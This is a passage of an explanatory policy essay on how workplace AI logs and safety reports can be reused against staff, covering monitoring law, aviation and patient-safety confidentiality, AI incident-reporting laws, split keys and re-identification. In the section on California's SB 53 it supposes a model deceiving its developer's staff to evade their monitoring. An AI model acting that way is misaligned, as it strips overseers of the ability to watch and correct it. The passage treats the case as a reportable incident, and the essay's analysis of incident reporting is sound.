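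Italian employers may install equipment that could monitor staff remotely only if they need it for organisational reasons, workplace safety or the protection of property. They must first reach an agreement with union representatives or, if that fails, get approval from the labour inspectorate. Since 2015 they have needed neither for tools that employees use to do their jobs. An employer might try to classify an AI assistant and its log as such a tool, but Italy's data-protection authority has resisted a similar argument about email. In 2024 it advised that keeping data about who emailed whom for more than 21 days will usually require an agreement or approval. Keeping AI logs that identify employees by name for six months probably would too.

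Once the employer has met these conditions, Italian law allows it to use the information for all purposes connected with the job, including discipline, provided it complies with data-protection law and explains beforehand how the tools work and how it will carry out checks. The statute therefore gives unions some control over whether a log exists but explicitly allows the employer to reuse the log.

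EU countries had to write the Platform Work Directive into national law by 2 December 2026. The directive does not cover the benefits office, but it bars platforms from processing data about workers' emotional states or private conversations, and from using data to predict whether they will join a union. Platforms must explain their monitoring systems to workers and their representatives, and a human must make any decision to suspend or terminate someone's account.

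The United States has no general federal law on monitoring employees. The Electronic Communications Privacy Act of 1986 restricts the interception of messages, but its exceptions for consent and business use leave employers fairly free to monitor their own systems. New York requires private employers to tell new staff in writing that their email, phone and internet use may be monitored, and to have staff acknowledge the notice. An employer that has done this can later use the records to discipline staff without giving a new reason. The state attorney general enforces the law, and employees cannot sue under it.

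California comes closer to the GDPR. Its consumer privacy law has covered employee data since 2023 and applies mainly to larger businesses. They must disclose why they collect data and may use it only for those purposes or for others compatible with the context, which depends partly on what employees would reasonably expect. From 2027, they must also give notice before using automated technology in place of human judgement for significant decisions, such as promotions and dismissals. That rule probably wouldn't cover a manager who reads override rates and makes the decision herself. A California anti-discrimination regulation requires employers to keep data from automated systems used in employment decisions for four years, which is longer than a French employer could usually justify keeping named performance data.

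Neither state's law covers public agencies, whose employees can instead invoke the constitutional ban on unreasonable searches. That ban gave little protection to Jeff Quon, a police sergeant in Ontario, California, whose department had issued him a pager with a monthly text limit. A lieutenant told him that nobody would read his messages if he paid for going over the limit. The department later obtained transcripts to check whether the limit was too low for police work, found sexually explicit personal messages and referred him for an internal investigation. In 2010 the US Supreme Court unanimously found the search reasonable. As in the German foundry, the employer's assurance did not stop it from using the record.

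### Whether the law protects candour

These rules protect privacy better than they protect candour. Shorter storage, weekly totals and limits on managers' access reduce the number of people who could hold a remark against Holm. But she has to decide what to type before she knows whether her employer will obey the rules. In the reporting model, she needs to believe that the chance of reuse is low, and she has little reason to believe this if courts admit records that the employer promised to delete. Remedies also come late and mostly go to someone else. Inspectors visited Amazon in 2019, the appeal ended in 2025, and the state received the fine.

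An employer can comply with privacy law and still discourage staff from reporting AI errors. An Italian company might do this by announcing that it can use its log in disciplinary cases. A works council could make an employer's promise not to use the log this way more believable, because the council can ask a court to stop a breach. But no published study shows whether staff who have a works council report more AI errors.

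The German judges' distinction between deliberate breaches and other conduct should discourage candour less than a rule admitting everything, since people who report errors are usually describing honest mistakes. The FAA has a similar condition that a violation must be inadvertent. But Holm cannot be sure how a court will see her conduct, especially if a limit on overrides has led her to leave a known error uncorrected.

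Only the Platform Work Directive directly protects people who challenge an AI system's output. It requires platforms to give staff who oversee automated systems the authority to override decisions, and it bars platforms from dismissing, disciplining or otherwise penalising them for doing that job. The AI Act will require Holm's office to give her the necessary authority, but apart from whistleblower protection for people who report breaches of the Act, it has no equivalent safeguard for a reviewer who uses that authority.

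## Legal and technical limits on reuse

Monitoring law treats a frank remark about a faulty system like any other personal data. Aviation and medicine have laws specifically for safety reports, and the drafters of those laws had to decide what happens when a prosecutor, a patient or an employer wants a report for another purpose. Lawmakers have begun to require reports of AI incidents too, but they have given much less attention to how those reports might be reused.

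### Europe's aviation regulation

EU Regulation 376/2014, which has applied since November 2015, replaced the 2003 directive that had adopted Denmark's mix of compulsory and confidential reporting. Airlines, airports and national authorities collect reports of anything that endangered an aircraft or could have done so, including near misses. No one who handles a report, including the reporter's employer, may use it to attribute blame or liability, or for any purpose except aviation safety.

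Three narrower rules support it:

- An employer may not treat anyone worse because of what a report contains. This protects the reporter and the colleagues whom the report mentions.
- Nobody may use a report against those people in disciplinary or administrative proceedings.
- A state may not start proceedings over an unintentional breach that it knows about only because someone reported it. National criminal law takes priority over this rule, so a prosecutor may still be able to bring charges in a country that treats a careless mistake as a crime.

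These protections cover ordinary mistakes, even bad ones, but not wilful misconduct. They also do not cover "manifest, severe and serious disregard of an obvious risk" combined with a profound failure of professional responsibility, if together they cause foreseeable damage or seriously compromise safety.

The regulation also includes measures meant to make the promise believable. Each organisation must consult staff representatives and adopt internal rules on fair treatment, and each country must name a body that hears complaints from staff. Aviation and judicial authorities must agree in advance how they will cooperate. With such an agreement, the Dutch controllers at Schiphol could have known their legal position before they filed anything, though the regulation lets each country decide what the agreement contains.

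The EU's Court of Justice has read the confidentiality rules broadly. The broadcaster RTL had asked the Dutch government for occurrence information related to the destruction of Malaysia Airlines flight MH17 over Ukraine. In January 2024 the court held that neither the public nor the media has a right to such information.

### American hospitals

The American equivalent for medicine is the Patient Safety and Quality Improvement Act of 2005. The US health department's *Understanding Confidentiality of Patient Safety Work Product* explains that the Act's protections exist to encourage people to report and analyse medical errors. An earlier federal law on peer review, in which doctors assess one another's work, did not create a privilege, a rule that keeps material out of legal proceedings. According to *The Federal Lawyer* (2013), some courts took this omission as a deliberate refusal by Congress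 to create one.

Under the 2005 Act, a hospital can send reports to a patient safety organisation, an outside body that reviews material from more than one provider. The U.S. Code uses the term "patient safety work product" for the reports, analyses and statements that the hospital prepares for and sends to this body. Lawyers cannot obtain this material by subpoena or in discovery, the exchange of evidence before a trial. Journalists cannot get it through freedom-of-information requests, and state licensing boards cannot use it to discipline a doctor. Anyone who knowingly or recklessly discloses identifiable material faces a penalty of up to $10,000 for each disclosure, before adjustment for inflation.

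A criminal court can still use the material, but a judge must first examine it in private. The judge must find that it contains evidence of a crime, that it matters to the case and that the same information is not reasonably available elsewhere.

The definition excludes the patient's medical record, any other original record, and information that exists separately from the reporting system. A hospital cannot make such a record privileged by sending a copy to the safety organisation.

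State courts have used this exclusion to narrow the privilege. In *Tibbs v. Bunnell* (2014), a surgical nurse at a Kentucky hospital had filed an internal report about an operation after which the patient died. Kentucky's Supreme Court ruled that the Act did not protect information that state regulations already required the hospital to record. In 2016 the court softened this position and allowed hospitals to collect such information inside the protected system, but the privilege did not cover whatever they needed to satisfy the state's rules. Florida's Supreme Court went further in *Charles v. Southern Baptist Hospital* (2017). Voters had given patients a constitutional right to see records of adverse medical incidents, and the court held that a hospital could not withhold those records by placing them in its federal reporting system. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

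Under these rulings, a nurse writing a report cannot be sure whether a patient's lawyer will read it. The rulings also suggest that if a law requires an organisation to keep an AI log, an American court would probably not let the organisation make it confidential by sending it through a safety programme. Holm's remark about the payslips would be part of an original record and so unprotected. The same words in a separate report to an outside safety body might be protected if a similar law existed for benefits offices.

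### Protecting the reporter and restricting the report

A law against retaliation protects people from being punished for reporting, while a use restriction limits how the contents of their reports can be used. The U.S. Code bars a hospital from dismissing someone, denying them promotion or damaging their professional standing because they reported in good faith. If a nurse reports that she gave a patient the wrong dose, this clause stops the hospital from punishing her for the report but not for the error. The privilege does not prevent that punishment either, because it applies to courts, agencies and licensing boards and does not mention a hospital's own appraisals. A rule like the European aviation one would protect her, because it covers what the report contains as well as the decision to file it.

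A use restriction alone has the opposite weakness. A manager who is barred from citing Holm's report can still give her worse shifts for being a nuisance. Holm would then need a right to sue and a realistic chance of proving why her shifts changed.

Under the American Act, a hospital run by a state government cannot claim the privilege, which keeps reports out of court, unless it has agreed that employees may sue it for retaliation. Other lawmakers could set the same condition for employers.

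### AI incident laws

Under Article 73 of the EU's AI Act, the provider of a high-risk system must report serious incidents to the market surveillance authority, the national regulator that supervises such products. The provider usually has up to 15 days to report, but less time for deaths and for serious disruption of critical infrastructure. Article 78 requires authorities to keep what they receive confidential, particularly trade secrets, but it does not stop them from using a report to investigate and fine the provider that sent it.

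California and New York regulate companies that train the largest AI models, those that need more than 10^26 computing operations to train. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) gives these companies 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's RAISE Act allows 72 hours and takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Companies there must send their reports to a new office in the state's Department of Financial Services.

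| Law | Who receives a report | Public disclosure | Use against the reporter or firm | Staff who raise concerns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU aviation regulation | Employer's safety staff or an authority | Anonymised or aggregated information only | Barred, except for wilful misconduct or extreme negligence | Employer may not penalise them for what they report |
| US patient-safety act | Outside safety organisation | Exempt | Barred in legal and licensing proceedings, with an exception for crime | Employer may not penalise them for reporting |
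| EU AI Act | National regulator | Authorities have a duty of confidentiality | Allowed | Whistleblower protection for reporting breaches of the Act |
| California, SB 53 | Office of Emergency Services | Exempt | Allowed | Protection for staff who manage the gravest risks |
| New York, RAISE Act | Office in the Department of Financial Services | Exempt | Allowed | No specific protection, only general labour law |

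None of the three AI laws restricts how reports can be used. The two American state laws exempt reports from public-records requests, which keeps them from journalists and competitors. But the exemption is not a legal privilege, so someone who sues the company can still ask for the company's copy.

California's office may also pass reports to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and other state agencies. It must first strongly consider the risks to trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety and national security, but it does not have to consider whether companies will report less frankly afterwards. The New York State Senate's *Section 1422 Reporting* (2026) requires the receiving office to consider sending reports to the attorney general, who can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. American pilots, by contrast, trusted NASA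 partly because it kept their names from the agency that could punish them.

The effect on a company's candour depends on what it has to admit. Suppose a model deceived its developer's staff to evade their monitoring. This counts as a critical safety incident if it shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The company then discovers that it had skipped a check promised in its published safety framework, a separate violation that can cost a large developer up to $1 million in California. The incident report only has to give the date, the reason the incident qualifies, whether it involved internal use of the model, and "a short and plain statement" of what happened, so the company could file on time without mentioning the skipped check.

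Suppose a company puts the chance of the maximum $1 million fine at 50% if it admits it skipped a check and 20% if it doesn't. These probabilities are invented. The expected cost is $500,000 for admitting it and $200,000 for staying silent, so the company gains by staying silent unless it values candour at more than $300,000. If failing to mention the skipped check also made the report misleading, a second fine could double the expected cost of silence to $400,000. A company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the threshold for a large developer, would probably worry more about lawsuits and its reputation than about either fine.

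New York's wording reduces one incentive for companies to avoid learning about incidents. The 72-hour reporting period starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred, or when it learns enough to reasonably believe so. A company therefore cannot delay the deadline by never reaching a formal conclusion. California's period starts when a company "discovers" the incident, which leaves more room to dispute the start date.

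SB 53 protects individual staff far more than it protects the reports. It covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, if they reasonably believe that the company has broken the law or poses a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe. They can report their concerns to the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal channel and send monthly updates to anyone who uses it. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a dismissal, the company must produce clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed them anyway. A judge deciding whether to halt retaliation must also consider the chilling effect on other employees.

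An engineer outside the safety team has to rely on California's general whistleblower law. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* has no section on staff who raise concerns, but the state's labour law protects workers who disclose substantial dangers to public health or safety.

Small failures and near misses mostly fall outside all three AI laws. California and New York define a catastrophic risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion in damage. Even the AI Act's lower threshold generally requires serious harm or a breach of rules that protect fundamental rights. Holm corrected the payslip error before it harmed the claimant, so the office would probably have nothing to report. Her account would depend on whatever internal process the office had. An international statement of AI safety research priorities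 (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) lists clear processes for escalating concerns and reporting incidents as a priority for protecting consumers, which suggests that many organisations still lack them.

### Technical barriers

A legal promise limits reuse only if people obey it or a court enforces it. Technical barriers make some kinds of reuse difficult even for someone willing to break the promise.

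| Measure | What it stops | What still gets through |
|---|---|---|
| Separate stores for names and events | Analysts seeing who made each decision | Matching decision times with the staff rota |
| Access tied to a declared purpose | Browsing and open-ended exports | False declarations |
| Short retention | Uses that nobody has thought of yet | Copies made before deletion |
| Aggregate-only analysis | Appraising one person from the results | Totals for very small groups |
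| A log of who reads the log | Reading in secret | Misuse that nobody checks for |
| Split keys | One person opening the names alone | Two keyholders acting together |

With separate stores, the benefits office would put a code such as R17 in the log instead of Holm's name, and keep the list linking codes to names on another system with different administrators. An engineer could see that R17 had overridden three refusals involving old payslips. Comparing exact times in the log with the staff rota could still reveal who R17 was, so the office should also withhold those times from anyone who does not need them.

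Tying access to a purpose works best when the purpose determines what the reader receives. Europe's aviation regulation takes this approach to the central database of reports. An airline, manufacturer or university must explain on a form why it wants information and how it will use it. An official then supplies only what that purpose strictly requires. Information that does not concern the applicant's own equipment, operations or field is aggregated or anonymised, unless certain applicants give a detailed written justification for more. Anyone who uses the information for another purpose may lose future access and face penalties. Flock's police customers also had to type a reason for each search, but in most cases the reason did not limit what they saw.

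The same regulation requires officials to record every request and what they did about it, and the European Commission shares the list with its counterparts in other countries. A company refused in one country therefore cannot easily try again in another. In the benefits office, a log of who read each entry would show that Holm's manager opened hers the day before her appraisal. Somebody outside the management line would need to check the log, because otherwise it would only record what the manager did.

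Short retention is the only measure in the table that also keeps records out of reach of a court order, provided the order arrives after routine deletion. Once a lawsuit is likely, an organisation usually has to stop deleting relevant material. The office could delete the list of names after 60 days and keep the events for the six months that the AI Act will require, unless another law obliges it to record who decided each claim. Engineers investigating a fault from more than 60 days ago would then have no record of whom to ask.

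Aggregate-only analysis gives managers totals and hides individual entries, but a manager can sometimes work out one person's figures by subtraction. If 12 reviewers made 94 overrides and the 11 full-time reviewers made 81 of them, the only part-time reviewer made 13. To prevent this, the software must either block queries about small groups and pairs of queries whose difference reveals one person, or add a little random noise to each total. The noise makes the totals slightly wrong but the subtraction unreliable.

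### A key split three ways

Someone must still be able to look up a name when there is a good reason, such as to ask Holm what she noticed. At U.S. airlines, a union gatekeeper does this. A split key divides the same power among several holders, so nobody has to trust a single person.

The office could encrypt the list of names and give the safety team, a worker representative and an outside auditor one share of the key each. Any two shares would open the list. The cryptographer Adi Shamir published the method in 1979. It works because it takes two points to determine a straight line.

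Let the key be the number 42. The office picks a random slope, say 17, and draws the line *y* = 42 + 17*x*. It then gives out three points on the line:

- The safety team gets the point at *x* = 1, which is 59.
- The worker representative gets the point at *x* = 2, which is 76.
- The auditor gets the point at *x* = 3, which is 93.

If the safety team and the auditor cooperate, they see that *y* rises by 34 over two steps, so the slope is 17. Subtracting 17 from 59 gives the key, 42. On its own, the safety team knows only that the line passes through 59 at *x* = 1, and a line through that point could start from any number. Real systems use very large numbers and arithmetic that wraps around like a clock, so that nobody can learn anything about the key from a single share.

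Each pair of holders serves a different purpose. The safety team and the worker representative would handle routine questions to reviewers. If the representative refused to expose a colleague suspected of a crime, the safety team and the auditor could open the list. If managers told the safety team to hide a scandal, the representative and the auditor could open it. A manager who wanted override rates for appraisals could order the safety team to hand over its share, but would still need a second share from another holder.

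If each of the three holders has a 5% chance of leaking their share in a given year, independently of the others, the chance that at least two leak is about 0.7%. If any one holder could open the list alone, the chance of exposure would be about 14%. Requiring all three shares would make exposure even less likely, but the office would lose access if any holder lost their share. With the same 5% chance of loss, the yearly chance of losing access would be about 14%, compared with 0.7% when any two shares are enough.

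The calculation fails if the keyholders are not independent. An auditor who depends on the office for next year's contract may give in to the same manager who controls the safety team. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) raises this problem for audits of AI companies and recommends disclosing financial relationships, limiting moves between auditors and the companies they audit, and finding new ways to pay auditors. The office would need similar rules for its third keyholder.

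Two holders who rebuild the key to look up Holm can also read every other name on the list. The office can avoid this by encrypting each name with a separate key, or by using software that combines the shares to unlock one entry without revealing the key to anyone. Neither method protects the list from a judge, who can order two holders to cooperate.

### Recognising people without their names

Removing names protects people less if the remaining entries are distinctive. *Auditing Identity and Timing Signals in Operational Logs* (Hendel, 2026) tested how well software can link records by their content alone. The tests used seven public datasets, including records of intensive-care patients, hard drives, mortgages, ships and students on a learning website.

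The test for patients pairs one record with another from 6 to 24 hours later. In half of the pairs, the later record belongs to the same patient, and in the rest it belongs to a different patient observed at the same point in their stay. A program learns to tell the two kinds of pair apart and then scores pairs from patients who were not in its training data. The result is the chance that it scores a randomly chosen same-patient pair higher than a randomly chosen different-patient pair. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1.

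The score was 0.879 (95% interval 0.860 to 0.897) using only counts of how often staff had taken each kind of measurement in the previous six hours, without names or clinical readings. For students' clicks, with records 14 to 60 days apart, it was 0.660. It dropped to 0.540 using only students' total clicks and number of sites visited, without the breakdown by activity, so most of the signal came from what they clicked on.

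Part of this comes from recognising a type of person. When Hendel chose the comparison patient from the five most similar ones available, the score for measurement counts fell to 0.685. The score for students' clicks fell to 0.542, close to chance. The hospital counts still carried some information about the individual, while the clicks mostly showed what kind of student someone was.

A score of 0.879 means that the right record outscores a wrong one about 88% of the time, not that the program can pick out 88% of patients. Suppose an analyst compares one record with 200 later ones, exactly one of which belongs to the same person. About 12% of the 199 wrong records would score higher than the right one, so it would rank roughly 25th. In a group of ten, only about one wrong record would score higher. People are therefore much easier to identify in small teams than in large ones, and an analyst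 with many records per person could do better than in either example.

The test linked records to each other and not to names, but linked records can still reveal who a person is. Suppose the office gives each reviewer a new code every day so that nobody can follow one person through the log. A program might still link Holm's days by her speed, her types of claim and how often she overrides. If her manager remembers that she handled claim 88-2041 on 12 March, that entry would identify her on all the linked days. If she kept the code R17 all year, the manager could use that entry to find all her others without a program.

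These tests did not include caseworkers, so the scores for a benefits log could be higher or lower. Typed reasons might raise them, since people have habits of phrasing. How the office prepares the data also matters. When software filled each missing reading with the patient's last one, patients became much easier to recognise, and the score rose from 0.916 to 0.993. An organisation could run Hendel's published software on its own log before sharing it, although twenty people are too few for the identity test to work. Even if this program found little and gave a low score, others might still find more.

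### When barriers protect the wrong people

Every barrier described here could also help an employer hide something. The Florida hospital used the patient-safety law to withhold records from the family of an injured patient. Reporters found immigration searches in Flock's logs that the police agencies holding the same logs had not disclosed. If the benefits office restricts access to Holm's remark, a claimant it wrongly refused loses good evidence that staff knew about the fault. Auditors need records too. Brundage and colleagues argue that outsiders are right to distrust companies "checking their own homework", and that serious audits require deep access to unpublished company information.

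Auditors can mostly avoid the conflict, because examining safety is the purpose that a use restriction permits. The same authors suggest showing the most sensitive material to a few members of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement, and then publishing the conclusions. They also want legal protection for auditors who act in good faith, designed to leave no gap in liability.

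Working reporting schemes deal with wrongdoing by making exceptions to the protection they promise. The European aviation regulation withdraws its protection in cases of wilful misconduct or extreme negligence. NASA passes reports of crimes and accidents to the authorities with names attached. An American judge can allow disclosure of patient-safety material that contains evidence of a crime. NASA still receives about 100,000 reports a year, so people will evidently report in large numbers despite exceptions, provided these are narrow and known in advance.

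Exceptions for crime do little for someone harmed by an ordinary mistake. The American patient-safety law helps such people by leaving original records open, so a patient can still use the medical chart even if the hospital's discussion of the error is privileged. The benefits office could divide its records in the same way. A claimant could obtain the document the model read, its output, and the time and result of the decision, while Holm's safety report stayed confidential. With these records, the claimant could prove that the model had misread the payslip, but would find it harder to prove that the office had known for weeks. To compensate, the law could require the office to recheck every similar claim once a report reveals a fault, and to tell the people affected, so that they get their money without having to sue for the report.

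Some cases will remain hard. Suppose Holm has used up her allowed overrides and knowingly approves a wrongful refusal, then reports it. A prosecutor might call this wilful misconduct, while her union would blame the limit. If she expects the prosecutor's view to win, she won't file a report that would expose the limit. It would help if someone other than her employer decided whether she had committed misconduct, and if the rules stated beforehand that following a manager's limit is not misconduct.

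### Signs that candour is falling

An organisation that adds a new use for its log should check whether people have become less frank. The clearest sign is a fall in reports while incidents detected by other means hold steady. Suppose auditors re-examine 2,000 of the benefits office's 30,000 claims each quarter, chosen at random, and managers gain access to the log between the two quarters shown here:

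| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Reports from staff | 300 | 150 |
| Incidents found in the 2,000 audited claims | 40 | 40 |
| Of those, incidents that staff had reported | 20 | 10 |

Incidents have held steady at about 600 across all claims, while the share that staff reported has fallen from half to a quarter. A drop this large would happen by chance less than one time in twenty. If each audit had checked only 1,000 claims and found 20 incidents, with staff reporting ten the first time and five the second, the drop could plausibly be due to chance. An office that wants an early warning therefore has to pay for a fairly large audit.

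Other signs are cheaper to collect but easier to misread:

- Staff keep reporting faults in the software but stop reporting their own mistakes.
- Stated reasons become shorter or more alike, and stock phrases such as "Evidence reviewed" spread.
- More reports arrive without a name, or fewer authors agree to answer follow-up questions.
- The office learns of faults first from appeals, journalists or departing staff, when its own reviewers must have seen them.

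A new form could shorten the stated reasons, and a new model version could change the mix of faults. The office can partly rule out such causes by first opening the log to managers in only a few teams and comparing those teams with the rest. If stated reasons become bland only in those teams, the new form is not the cause, since every team uses it.

The office should track these signs by team, because a count of frank comments per caseworker would soon become one more target.
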